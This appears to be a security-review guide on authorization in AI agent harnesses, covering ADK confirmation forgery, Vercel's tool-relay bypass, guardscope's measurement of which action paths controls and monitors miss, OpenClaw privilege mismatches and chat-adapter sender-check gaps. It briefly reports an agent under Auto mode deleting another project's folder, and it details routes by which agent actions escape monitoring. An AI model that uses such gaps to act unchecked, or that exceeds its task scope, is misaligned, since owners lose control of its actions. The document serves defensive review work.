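According to the bulletin, Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber reported the flaw. Their finding shows why the inventory should include a harness's public API, even if the product's designers expected every tool call to begin with the model.

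#### Google

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents, can hold a tool call until someone confirms it. OSV's *Google-ADK Continuation Forgery* (2026) reproduces a record that Google issued. When ADK received a confirmation, it did not verify that:

- the tool was registered to the agent that was running
- the tool required confirmation in the first place
- the confirmed arguments matched those in the original call

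The last omission matters because a reviewer's approval of a ten-pound refund should not be usable for a thousand-pound one. Without the comparison, ADK had evidence that someone had approved a call, but not that they had approved this one.

The flaw affected versions before 2.5.0. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-18236*, the update validates confirmations more strictly, so that a request must be properly associated with what the agent is executing.

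To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to be able to alter or add events in the session history. The record still gives the flaw 9.3 out of 10, on the assumption that an attack needs no special conditions or privileges. The danger in a particular product must have depended on who could write to that history. The history is therefore part of the route a reviewer is tracing, and if a harness reads its approvals from stored events, the inventory has to include everything that can write those events.

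#### Vercel

Vercel publishes packages that connect its agent software to other companies' coding agents. Two of these packages, for the open-source agent OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex, contained the same flaw. Each has a relay that carries tool requests from a sandbox to the host machine, where the tools run.

*CVE-2026-64651*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the OpenCode package. The relay could recognise a requester by how its process had been started, and it did not require a matching tool call from the model. Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency, could therefore use tools on the host, potentially including ones that look up secrets or deploy software. The flaw existed only on Linux and only during an active session with at least one host tool.

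Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* covers the matching flaw in the Codex package. Its description mistakenly names the OpenCode package, but its product field correctly names Codex. OpenCode package version 1.0.28 and Codex package version 1.0.29 removed the old way of recognising requesters. The relay now accepts a request only if it has an authorization derived from a tool call that the model made. That authorization expires quickly, can be used only once and must match both the tool's name and its exact input.

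Vercel's fix ties permission to execution more closely than AWS's. AWS's validation covers one entry point to the dispatching loop, and would not cover a second if the service had one. Vercel's relay requires evidence for every request when it crosses from the sandbox to the host. The two systems are designed differently, however, and AWS's simpler check may be enough for a service whose entry points AWS controls.

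### Measuring how many routes a control covers

An inventory made by reading code can be wrong because the running system may behave differently from what the reviewer expects. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a framework that predicts which actions a security control can check, then compares the prediction with what the operating system recorded.

The framework distinguishes 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. A tool call to a remote server over the web is one path, and a call to a tool server on the same machine is another. A path counts as checked if it passes through a point where the control makes a decision, and as bypassed if it passes through no such point and nothing else blocks it. It counts as prevented if a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. Some results are conditional because they depend on how the owner has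 connected the parts.

Toyoda and colleagues derived the expected result for each path under eight designs, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the table below, "gateway" means any intermediary between a harness and its tool servers, not OpenClaw's Gateway. The counts leave out conditional results.

| Where the control sits | Paths checked, of 15 | Why |
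|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing evaluates the actions |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Only proxied tool calls cross it |
| Same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, plus 1 prevented | The block adds no policy decision |
| Gateway that also carries local tool calls | 3, plus 1 prevented | More tool calls cross it |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | It covers actions that the harness dispatches |
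| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | The gateway adds detail to existing checks |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | It covers the same dispatched actions |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Nearly every effect passes through the kernel |

Five of the 15 paths bypass every design except the kernel. A stricter gateway policy would not help with those, since their requests never reach the gateway. However, monitoring at the kernel exposes file names and network addresses but not the tool or conversation behind them, and it also records events from unrelated programs on the same machine. A harness can inspect a tool's name, its arguments and the session.

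#### From source code to kernel records

The first stage of guardscope examines a control's source code. For each path, a fixed checklist lists what the control would have to intercept and what code would count as evidence that it does. The stage then gives a verdict of checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and cites the files that support it.

The second stage runs a real harness with a control in place. A script replays 15 fixed actions without a language model, so that every run is the same. Before measuring, the script attempts an action that the policy must deny, and it continues only if the control blocks the action and records the denial. Without this check, a control that had not finished starting could appear to miss everything.

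During the run, a sensor called Tracee records events in the kernel. The framework compares this record with the control's log. If an action took effect and the log contains no decision about it, the control missed it. If the log contains a denial, the framework also checks the kernel record to confirm that the action did not happen. The control's developer therefore cannot establish coverage from the control's log alone.

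Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with the Pi harness. They also ran OpenClaw with the first kind of gateway, and its counts matched Pi's. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway and ActPlane, a research system that enforces rules in the kernel.

Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls in the script, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions and denied one of them. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action that fell into a documented gap in its monitoring. On these figures, the two arrangements together would have missed only one of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

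#### How far the results go

The 15 replayed actions covered only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other eleven, including every conditional path, come from analysis of the designs rather than measurement.

Toyoda and colleagues write that the runs confirmed their expectations for the actions they tested, including in the kernel. That is generous to the kernel design, because the derived table counts tool calls among the 13 paths that a kernel control can check, yet ActPlane missed every tool call in the script. They explain that 13 is an upper limit and that actual coverage depends on which kernel events a product monitors. This is reasonable, but it means the figure describes what a kernel control could check rather than what ActPlane checked.

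Their conclusion that combining controls below the kernel adds information but no coverage holds for the five paths that all of those designs miss. For two other paths, however, the derived table lists a gateway alone as conditional but a gateway combined with harness permissions as a bypass. Adding these permissions shouldn't make the gateway less effective, so the combined design may deserve the same conditional result.

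The list of paths may be incomplete too. Toyoda and colleagues developed it in discussion with two AI models, with each side proposing candidates and reviewing the other's until they agreed. They sensibly started from routes in real harnesses, but agreement among reviewers does not prove that the fifteen paths are the only ones. A team that uses the list for its own inventory may need to add rows.

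Finally, guardscope measures whether an action goes through a check, but that check may require too little privilege. OpenClaw's `agent` method required only the `operator.write` scope for a session reset, while the direct method required an administrator. The reset through `agent` would presumably still count as checked under guardscope's definition.

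## Comparing the privilege that similar commands demand

An inventory records which scope each route requires. In the privilege-ordering check, the reviewer compares those scopes with what the actions do. An action with at least as much impact as another should require at least as much privilege.

For two actions *a* and *b*, let a ≼ b mean that *b* has at least as much impact as *a*. Let r(a) be the privilege that the harness requires for *a*, and let p ≤ q mean that a caller with privilege *q* can do everything that *p* permits. The check is:

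```
if a ≼ b, then r(a) ≤ r(b)
```

In the earlier example of two sibling handlers, *a* is changing the bot's greeting and *b* is adding someone to the list of people whose commands it accepts. Adding a trusted person clearly has more impact, but it required only write permission, while changing the greeting required an administrator, so the pair fails the check.

When two actions have the same impact, the rule applies in both directions, so they should require the same privilege. This includes two routes to the same action, such as resetting a session directly and resetting it through `agent`.

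The check only finds inconsistencies, so a harness that let any user run any command would pass. When a pair fails, the formula doesn't show whether to raise the requirement for *b* or lower the one for *a*. To decide, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the project's documentation or its treatment of similar commands.

### Scopes that have no order

OpenClaw's scopes already have a partial order. According to OpenClaw, `operator.admin` satisfies every other scope, and `operator.write` satisfies `operator.read`, the two session scopes, and the ordinary scope for voice sessions. But neither `operator.write` nor `operator.approvals` satisfies the other. A new scope will be related only to `operator.admin` unless the developers define other relations.

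A reviewer should therefore look for every pair where r(a) ≤ r(b) fails, including pairs where neither requirement is lower than the other. In the `/approve` flaw described earlier, the chat command accepted `operator.write` where the direct method required `operator.approvals`. A search for lower scopes would have missed this, since `operator.write` isn't lower than `operator.approvals`. Release 2026.2.2 made `/approve` require `operator.approvals` or `operator.admin` from Gateway clients, according to the copy of the advisory in Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*.

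GitLab's *GHSA-68f8-9mhj-h2mp* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. A caller with `operator.approvals` but no read scope could not list the available models through the direct method, `models.list`. The same caller could get the list over HTTP, because that route checked the caller's token but not its scopes.

Some published work orders actions or authority in a related way. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) orders tool calls by how much they allow, and FLINT (see the static-analysis methods below) uses levels of authority. No public tool appears to apply the privilege-ordering check to a harness's chat commands. In the OpenClaw advisories, people made the comparison by hand.

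### The `/allowlist` report

The most explicit comparison is in GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83, the `/allowlist` advisory that GitLab dates to 30 March 2026. The flaw affected releases 2026.1.20 to 2026.3.23 and scores 6.5 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1. Without checking the client's scope, the handler could make lasting changes to the lists of permitted senders in OpenClaw's configuration and to a separate store of people admitted by pairing.

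The reporter compared `/allowlist` with four other commands that make changes. The scopes below apply to clients that send these commands through the Gateway.

| Command | What it changes | Scope that was enough before the fix | Scope for changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/config` | OpenClaw's configuration | `operator.write`, up to 2026.3.2 | `operator.admin`, from 2026.3.7 |
| `/mcp` | Settings for MCP tools | Already `operator.admin` in 2026.3.23 | `operator.admin` |
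| `/plugins` | Plugin settings | Already `operator.admin` in 2026.3.23 | `operator.admin` |
| `/acp` | How the system runs | `operator.write`, before 2026.3.22 | `operator.admin`, from 2026.3.22 |
| `/allowlist` | Who may reach the bot | `operator.write`, up to 2026.3.23 | `operator.admin`, from 2026.3.24 |

The advisory doesn't describe what `/mcp` and `/plugins` change, so those two descriptions are based on the commands' names. The last column shows what each handler requires, which was not always enforced. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026), dated 2 July, confirms the inherited-route flaw described earlier, which let some `chat.send` requests bypass these gates.

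#### Working the check

`/config` and `/allowlist` pass if the reviewer compares them as whole commands. `/config` has more impact because it can change many more settings, and by late March it also required more privilege. The problem appears only when the reviewer compares the individual changes each command can make.

From release 2026.3.7, every lasting change that a Gateway client made through `/config` required `operator.admin`, however trivial the setting. Let *a* be the least important of those changes, and let *b* be adding a permitted sender through `/allowlist`. Then a ≼ b, but r(a) is `operator.admin` and r(b) is `operator.write`. A caller with `operator.write` cannot do everything an administrator can, so r(a) ≤ r(b) fails.

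A second advisory from the same day, which GitLab lists as GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9, compares `/allowlist` with `config.patch`, which administrators use to edit the same lists of permitted senders directly. This comparison is harder to dispute because nobody has to judge which of two changes matters more. However, it covers only the lists in the configuration, so the comparison with other commands is still useful for the pairing store.

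GitLab classifies this second advisory as CWE-269 (improper privilege management) rather than CWE-862, so a search for missing scope checks should include CWE-269 as well as the three classes introduced earlier.

#### Why the reporter argued from similar commands

The reporter had to show that OpenClaw itself reserved this kind of change for administrators. Showing only that someone with `operator.write` could edit the list would not have been enough, because OpenClaw's maintainers reject reports of intended behaviour.

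The four other handlers supplied evidence that this was, in the report's words, "a missing check on an existing" boundary and not a request for a new one. `/allowlist` was the command to correct, because the maintainers had recently tightened `/config` and `/acp`, and loosening those two to match it would have reversed their decisions.

The report also lists earlier advisories to show that it isn't a duplicate. One described an authorization flaw that let `/allowlist` make changes across accounts. Even after someone had found that flaw, the handler still lacked the scope check.

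Comparing similar commands may miss a flaw they all share. In release 2026.3.2, `/config`, `/acp` and `/allowlist` all accepted changes from Gateway clients with `operator.write`, so a reviewer who compared only those three would have found them consistent. The direct configuration methods already required `operator.admin`, so comparing the commands with them would have exposed the flaw in at least `/config` and `/allowlist`. The comparison should therefore include every route in the inventory, even those that don't resemble chat commands.

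### Which way the gaps ran

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26501 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces the `/config` advisory, GHSA-hfpr-jhpq-x4rm. Before the fix, OpenClaw checked that the sender could use commands and that the owner had enabled configuration changes from chat, but it didn't check the client's scope. The fix added a scope check for `/config set` and `/config unset`, but a client with `operator.write` can still view the configuration with `/config show`. The maintainers left the command's behaviour in ordinary messaging channels unchanged.

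The `/acp` advisory, GHSA-3w6x-gv34-mqpf, followed less than three weeks later. According to OSV, its fix separates read-only commands from those that make changes, and includes tests to check that a non-administrator is refused and an administrator succeeds. The same person, credited as tdjackey, reported both flaws.

The gaps did not all run in the same direction:

| Action | Compared with | Direction of the gap |
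|---|---|---|
| Configuration change through `/config` | Direct configuration methods | Same impact, less privilege |
| Change through `/acp` | `/config` after its repair | Similar impact, less privilege |
| New entry through `/allowlist` | Trivial change through `/config` | More impact, less privilege |
| Approval through `/approve` | Direct approval method | Same impact, unrelated scope |
| Model list over HTTP | `models.list` | Same impact, no scope required |
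| Delivery setting through `/send` | Its documented owner-only rule | Less privilege than the rule requires |
| Stop phrases and `/models` | Commands that change configuration | Less impact, less privilege |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-35620* (2026) describes a flaw in `/send`, a command that OpenClaw documented as owner-only. A sender who could use commands but wasn't the owner could still change whether and how the current session delivered its messages. For commands that arrive through the Gateway, OpenClaw treats the sender as the owner only if the client has `operator.admin`, so a reviewer can read "owner-only" as `operator.admin` when comparing `/send` with other commands. NixOS's security tracker lists the `/allowlist` flaw under the same CVE number.

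The privilege-ordering check doesn't detect the flaw in the last row. OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) describes two functions that didn't check the sender at all. Anyone whose message reached OpenClaw could stop an active session with certain ordinary phrases, or use `/models` to see information about models and their authentication. The flaw affected releases up to 2026.2.26, and release 2026.3.1 added the missing checks.

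Stopping a session has less impact than rewriting the configuration, so it can reasonably require less privilege, but requiring none was a mistake. To catch this, a reviewer also needs a minimum requirement for every command, such as the harness recognising the sender as authorized. Comparing the stop phrases with an explicit stop command might also have exposed the gap, but the advisory doesn't describe what privilege such a command required.

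### Ranking impact

The check needs a ranking of impact, but severity scores can be an unreliable source for one. Under CVSS version 3.1, the `/config` flaw scores 4.3 and the `/allowlist` flaw scores 6.5. The scores differ only because the scorers rated the damage to integrity low for `/config` and high for `/allowlist`. This is hard to justify, since `/config` can change many more settings and presumably the same lists of senders.

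A more basic problem with the scores is that CVSS raises them when an attack needs less privilege. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) gives the stop phrases and `/models` 5.3, which is higher than the score for the `/config` flaw. The vector strings differ only in that an attacker needed no privileges to stop a session and low privileges to change the configuration. A reviewer who used the scores to rank impact would therefore be comparing required privilege with a measure that already includes it.

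A better approach is to look at the action itself and ask whether someone can undo it, whether the change persists, how many people or sessions it affects, and whether it changes permissions. The OpenClaw sources don't combine these questions into a formal ranking, but many of the project's decisions are consistent with them.

#### Reversibility and persistence

OpenClaw lets people with `operator.sessions.write` archive and restore their own conversations, but never delete them. That makes sense if the ranking depends partly on whether an action can be undone. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, operators with `operator.write` can now delete sessions that are already archived. Deletion is still permanent, but having to archive the session first gives people a chance to notice a mistake.

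Persistence was central to the `/allowlist` report. The reporter confirmed that the command saved its changes rather than just displaying a success message. A temporary change can still do serious damage before it expires, so persistence shouldn't outweigh everything else.

#### Reach

The `/send` flaw also allowed a lasting change, but only to the current session's delivery policy. Its reporter cited this limit when rating the flaw medium severity, with a score of 5.4.

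Reach may also explain two seemingly contradictory changes to model selection in release 2026.8.1. One requires `operator.admin` for "keyed session model changes", while the other lets operators with `operator.write` change the current session's model. If a keyed change can target any session that the caller names, it has the wider reach and should require more privilege. The release notes list only the titles of these changes, so this explanation is an inference.

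The notes list the second change as a bug fix, so the maintainers also regard an excessive requirement as something to correct. The advisories more often describe a requirement that is too low. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-62186* (2026) describes how less-trusted callers could override the model over HTTP before release 2026.6.8, which should have required stronger authorization.

#### Changes to permissions

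An action that grants a permission should rank at least as high as the most powerful action the permission allows. Otherwise a caller could get around a strict requirement by first changing who meets it. By this rule, adding one name to a list of trusted senders has a large impact even though it changes only one line of configuration.

OpenClaw follows the rule in several places. Callers need `operator.admin` to assign roles, merge user profiles or give a session full permissions. The `node.invoke` flaw described earlier broke the rule by letting anyone who could run a command also change which commands needed approval.

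Some reads should require at least as much privilege as some writes. An entry in GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories describes how `skills.status`, which reports on an agent's skills, could return secrets from the configuration to clients with `operator.read`. The method changed nothing, but someone who obtains a password can use it to make changes elsewhere. OpenClaw already gives some reads more protection, with a separate scope, `operator.talk.secrets`, for reading voice settings that include secrets.

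### The risk lattice for MCP consent

*Options, Not Clicks*, from May 2026, contains a fully worked-out ordering of tool calls. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that intercepts an agent's calls to MCP servers and decides when to ask the user for permission. They wanted to replace the usual "Always Allow" button, which approves a tool whatever its arguments. A user who clicks it to let an agent search a sales folder for prices also lets the agent search their home directory.

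ConLeash describes each call by four properties:

- where the data comes from
- where the data goes
- whether the data is sensitive
- which effects the call has, such as reading, writing, deleting or executing

Each property has its own order. An exact file is below its parent folder, which is below the whole local file system, and the internal network is below the public internet. For effects, a set is below any larger set that contains it, so reading alone is below reading and writing together. If *i* is the input location, *o* the output location, *t* the sensitivity labels and *E* the effects, one call is below another when this holds for all four:

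```
(i, o, t, E) ⊑ (i′, o′, t′, E′)
    exactly when  i ⊑ i′,  o ⊑ o′,  t ⊆ t′  and  E ⊆ E′
```

Suppose a user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in a project folder. ConLeash permits a later read of one of those files without prompting the user, because the earlier approval covers it. If the agent tries to write to the file, ConLeash prompts the user because the approval does not cover writing. When several rules cover a call, ConLeash applies the most specific ones and prompts the user if they conflict. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

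#### Actions that cannot be compared

Many pairs of calls cannot be ordered under this definition. A call that only writes and a call that only deletes are incomparable, because neither set of effects contains the other. ConLeash does not rank either as worse, and permission for one does not extend to the other.

The same principle would work for a harness review. The reviewer could say that *b* has at least as much impact as *a* only if that holds separately for reversibility, persistence, reach and permissions. A new entry through `/allowlist` then has more impact than a trivial configuration change. Stopping everyone's sessions for a minute and permanently deleting one person's conversation can't be ranked, since the first has wider reach and the second is irreversible. This method produces fewer findings than a single numerical score, but each one is easier to defend to a maintainer.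 When two actions can't be ranked, the reviewer has to judge each action's privilege requirement on its own merits.

ConLeash's four properties would not be enough for this purpose because none of them covers whether an action changes permissions. Changing the bot's greeting and adding a trusted person would probably both count as writing non-sensitive data to a local file. If both changes are in the same settings file, ConLeash's more detailed rules about file locations wouldn't distinguish them either.

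#### What the evaluation measured

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls (3,538 steps) based on 13 real MCP servers. A language model generated the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash decided correctly at 98.2% of steps. It caught every call that went beyond an approved boundary but missed some violations of the users' fixed prohibitions.

The researchers also replayed 50 sessions from six developers at two companies and identified 291 calls that crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%). Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether each action is safe, detected 2.1%. Permanent approval of a tool or server detected none.

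Li and colleagues labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the result shows that ConLeash applies its ordering accurately, not that the 291 calls were harmful. They acknowledge that Auto mode has a different purpose, which is to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves. Some crossings did matter, however. In one session, Auto mode allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another.

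ConLeash uses a language model to place each call in the order and a fixed set of rules to make the decision. When a task involved several servers, the model sometimes classified a later call more strictly than an earlier call to the same tool, and ConLeash asked for permission unnecessarily. It handled 96.1% of single-server sequences without a mistake, but only 82.6% of those with several servers. The comparison was reliable, but the model's classification was less so. Reviewers who rank a long list of commands by hand may well have the same difficulty, so they should write down why they gave each action its rank.

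In a separate study with 16 participants, people chose lasting permissions for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary tool-level prompts. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people can work with permissions based on an ordering like this one when the program translates it into concrete choices.

### Impact that depends on arguments

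A harness may use one method for actions with very different impact, so it's more practical to let r depend on the arguments as well as the method. A single scope would have to be high enough for the method's most powerful use. For example, `chat.send` would require an administrator for every message, because a message can contain `/config set`.

OpenClaw does this for configuration commands sent through `chat.send`, as described earlier, and for several other methods. `tools.invoke` requires `operator.write`, but the caller must be an owner or administrator if the tool is `cron`, `gateway` or `nodes`. When a client with `operator.pairing` approves a new node, OpenClaw determines any additional scopes the client needs from the commands the node would offer.

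The reviewer should therefore divide a method into separate entries wherever its arguments change the impact. A method that changes settings may need many entries. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, which covers the outdated list of protected settings described earlier, mentions settings for command execution, network security and credential forwarding. These deserve far more protection than a cosmetic preference, although the same tool can change all of them. If a project cannot keep its classification of settings current, it is safer to require the higher privilege for any unclassified setting.

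### Deliberate exceptions

Some commands fail the check by design. In OpenClaw, a person with `operator.read` can change their own display name, avatar and credit preference, although changes normally need `operator.write` or more. OpenClaw's documentation describes this as a narrow exception. It gives no general permission to make changes, and editing someone else's profile still requires `operator.admin`.

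The lower requirement is probably justified here because the command changes only the caller's own profile, so the reviewer should record the exception and its conditions instead of reporting a flaw. It would be a flaw if the handler let callers change other people's profiles.

The HTTP routes show why those conditions matter. Under OpenClaw's trust model, some of them give full operator access to anyone who holds the shared secret, and GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff explicitly excludes such callers. Yet GHSA-68f8-9mhj-h2mp treats it as a flaw that a caller with only `operator.approvals` can use the HTTP model list. The two positions are compatible if the exception applies only to holders of the shared secret. An entry that records only "HTTP, full access" would hide the flaw, so the reviewer needs to note which credential the exception applies to.

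## Comparing event handlers across chat integrations

For people who write to the agent through Slack or Telegram, the channel adapter's lists do the work that scopes do for Gateway clients. To review an adapter, the reviewer therefore compares how its handlers check the sender. Four differences matter most:

- whether each handler checks the sender at all
- whether it does so before the event has any effect
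- which identity field it relies on
- what it does when information is missing

### How a reaction reaches the model

OpenClaw turns Slack message edits, deletions, reactions, pins and changes in channel membership into system events, which are short pieces of text that it queues for a session. It does the same with button presses, shortcuts and forms, and includes details such as the labels and values the person selected.

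If a handler doesn't check the sender, someone the owner has excluded can still add text to the agent's session, and the model can read it as part of its context. The text can't run a command by itself, so the harm depends on what the owner lets the agent do.

Each kind of event also has its own data, so developers usually write separate handlers. A reaction consists of an emoji and a reference to a message, whereas a button press has a selected value. OpenClaw's Slack adapter has separate files for messages, members, reactions and pins. If the sender check is in the code that prepares ordinary messages for the agent, reactions never go through that check.

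According to the GitHub Advisory Database, OpenClaw enforced the owner's rules for private messages on Discord when someone sent a message, but not when someone reacted to one. Release 2026.2.25 applied the same rules to both, and also fixed reactions on Slack, Telegram and Signal. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25480* (2026) traces the Telegram gap to release 2026.2.17, so it was about a week old when it was fixed.

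Private messages and group conversations can need separate fixes. According to another entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, OpenClaw did not apply the lists of permitted members and roles to reactions on Discord servers, and it queued the reactions as trusted system events.

### Slack handlers that checked the channel but not the sender

An owner can restrict a Slack bot by channel, by person or both. OSV's *Slack system events bypass sender authorization in member and message subtype handlers* (2026), also known as GHSA-v8cg-4474-49v8, describes handlers that applied only the channel restriction. These handlers processed membership changes, edited and deleted messages, and thread broadcasts, which are replies that also appear in the main channel.

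Someone in a permitted channel could add system events to a session without being on the owner's list of allowed people. The flaw affected only installations that relied on such lists, and its severity score was 5.4 out of 10. Release 2026.2.26 sent these events through a shared function that checks the sender.

The reaction and pin handlers had gained a shared sender check one release earlier. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's Slack reaction/pin sender-policy consistency issue in non-message ingress* (2026), the check covered the rules for private messages, the channel and the people permitted in that channel. Miggo's *GHSA-rm2p-j3r7-4x4j* adds that the old pin handler had checked only the channel, as the membership handler still did.

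Slack needed repairs both before and after these:

| Slack event | What was absent or late | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Slash command in a private message | The allowlist and group checks that other routes made | 2026.2.14 |
| Reaction or pin | Sender check | 2026.2.25 |
| Button press or form | Full sender check before accepting the event | 2026.2.25 |
| Membership change, edit, deletion or thread broadcast | Sender check | 2026.2.26 |
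| Earlier messages in a thread | Check on who wrote them | 2026.4.2 |

The slash-command flaw had the most direct effect because it let people carry out actions, whereas the system-event flaws let them add text to a session. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22453* reports that if the owner had opened private messages to everyone, anyone in the workspace who could message the bot privately could run its privileged commands.

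When a permitted user replied in a Slack thread, OpenClaw's handler checked that user against the allowlist but gave the model the earlier messages as background, including those from people who were not on the list. OSV's *Sender Allowlist Bypass via Slack Thread Context* scores this only 2.3. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the event that triggered the agent came from an authorized sender.

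Discord had the opposite gap to Slack's membership handler. Before release 2026.3.31, authorized users could use slash commands and command autocomplete in group conversations that the owner had not permitted, according to OSV's *Group DM Channel Allowlist Bypass via Discord Slash Commands*. The reviewer should therefore record checks on the user separately from checks on the conversation.

Events can also move between handlers. The Slack advisory lists thread broadcasts among the affected system events, but OpenClaw's documentation now describes them as ordinary user messages. After a change like this, the reviewer has to check that the new handler applies the same restrictions.

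### Checks that came after the effect

The Signal adapter had the right access checks, but reactions could take effect before the adapter ran them. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's Signal reaction-only status events could, in limited cases, be enqueued* (2026; GHSA-792q-qw95-f446), the handler could queue a status line for a reaction and return before reaching the code that checked the senders of ordinary private and group messages.

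A person who wasn't authorized to write to the agent could therefore put a line in its context that described a reaction. This was possible only if the owner had turned on reaction notifications, and it did not let the person send normal private messages or run commands on the host. Release 2026.2.25 moved the shared access checks ahead of the queue. A reviewer who only searched the old file for an access check would have found one and could have missed the flaw.

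Slack had a similar problem with interactive callbacks, which it sends when someone presses a button or submits a form that the bot has displayed. OSV's *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* (2026), or GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr, describes how OpenClaw could accept these callbacks before completing the sender checks, so an unauthorized member of a shared workspace could add text to an active session.

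According to the advisory, the flaw didn't admit anyone without authentication, cross from one Gateway to another or give higher privileges on the host by itself. The maintainers also repeat their advice about separate Gateways, but OpenClaw failed to apply a sender restriction the owner had set.

Late checks on callbacks turned up in two more adapters over the next ten weeks. Before release 2026.3.22, Mattermost callbacks could run action handlers before OpenClaw had finished checking the sender, according to the GitHub Advisory Database. This could be more serious than an extra line of text, because an action handler performs the button's action. On Telegram, OpenClaw marked callback users as authorized senders before it checked the list of people permitted to use commands. Release 2026.5.6 fixed this, according to the database.

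Vulnerability databases don't always record that the order was the problem. The GitHub Advisory Database lists the Mattermost flaw under CWE-285 and CWE-863, while OSV's *CVE-2026-35652* uses CWE-696, incorrect behaviour order. A search limited to CWE-696 would miss the Slack and Signal advisories, which both have CWE-863.

To compare whether two handlers check the sender before acting, the reviewer can find the first line in each that changes something outside the handler, such as queuing an event or running an action. Every path to that line should already have passed the sender check. Early returns need particular attention because a handler may process an unusual event near the top and return before reaching the check.

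### When the channel type is missing

Many adapters apply different rules to private messages and groups, so they must determine which kind of chat an event came from before choosing a rule. If that information is missing, a handler can reject the event (fail closed) or continue without the check (fail open).

OpenClaw's Mattermost handlers could fail open when an event lacked a channel type, according to GHSA-gp79-m99v-gjmh in the GitHub Advisory Database. Events normally went through the owner's policy for private messages, but these events could skip it, so OpenClaw might process something the policy should have stopped. According to the advisory, the impact is limited to installations where the feature is on and less trusted people can reach it. Release 2026.5.6 fixed the flaw, and until then the maintainers advised owners to restrict access to the bot and review errors about channel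 metadata.

VulnCheck's *Missing Channel Type Validation in Mattermost Event Handlers* classifies the flaw as CWE-636, the entry for failing open. It labels the severity low but scores it 6.3, which the GitHub Advisory Database rates moderate.

OpenClaw's integration with Feishu, a workplace chat service, had a subtler version of this flaw. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, when a reaction arrived without a chat type, OpenClaw could treat a group conversation as a private one. It would then apply the wrong policy to the event. The reaction could bypass both the list of people permitted in groups and the rule that someone must mention the bot before it responds, according to the same advisory.

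If a handler can't determine whether a message came from a private conversation or a group, it should look up the type elsewhere or refuse the event. Neither type is a safe default for every installation, because an owner might open private messages to everyone and restrict groups to a few people, or do the reverse.

This problem was already known in February. AISLE lists a high-severity flaw in which OpenClaw bypassed its access groups when a channel type lookup failed. The lookup is a separate case for the reviewer to consider, since it may time out or return an error even if the event is complete.

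The repaired Slack handlers for edits and deletions fail closed, meaning that OpenClaw won't queue an event if it can't establish who sent it. This will occasionally discard a legitimate event, but losing a notice about an edited message does little harm. Refusing ordinary messages would be more disruptive, though an error in the log would let the owner find the cause.

### Names that people can change

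A handler can check authorization at the right time and still compare the wrong field, as in the 13 name-matching flaws described earlier. Suwansathit and colleagues found them on platforms including Telegram, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. On Telegram, a username is optional, and its owner can give it up or transfer it. If a bot's owner authorizes a friend's username and the friend later gives it up, whoever claims it next gets the friend's access, even if nobody made a mistake in the settings.

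GitLab's *OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* (March 2026) reported that the adapter for Zalo, a messaging service, accepted groups by name instead of requiring their permanent IDs. A different group with the same name could pass the check if the owner's list of senders was also permissive.

OpenClaw made `allowFrom` match only IDs by default in *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*. An owner who wants to match Discord members by display name has to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. For Google Chat, the change also treats email addresses as changeable and recommends user IDs.

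Even so, according to the GitHub Advisory Database, Slack's list of permitted people could depend on display names until release 2026.5.3. A person could therefore receive all the agent access meant for someone else. The database gives this flaw a severity score of 8.6, compared with 5.3 for Slack's reaction flaw. It dates the Discord fix to release 2026.5.7 and has a matching entry for Matrix. IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) adds Microsoft Teams to the platforms where the problem persisted after the Telegram fix.

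VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* offers an explanation, based on another publication's analysis. When OpenClaw started, it could convert names on the owner's list into permanent IDs by looking up fields that users can edit. If this put the wrong person's ID on the list, every later check would accept that person, even if the adapter correctly compared permanent IDs when a message arrived.

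This account is second-hand, but it fits the wording of the advisories, which describe lists that "could bind to" changeable names. A reviewer should therefore trace both IDs in the comparison, the sender's in the incoming event and the one on the list, back to where OpenClaw obtained them.

### Webhook signatures

Permanent IDs are only useful if the event really came from the platform. Unless the handler verifies the webhook's signature or shared secret, any part of the request could be forged, including the sender's ID.

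OpenClaw did not validate the secret on Telegram webhooks before release 2026.2.2, according to OSV's *Authorization Bypass via Unauthenticated Telegram Webhook* (2026). The flaw affected only owners who had turned on webhook mode, but its severity score is 8.2. Restricting access to a list of numeric Telegram IDs would not have protected them, because a forged request could include an ID from the list.

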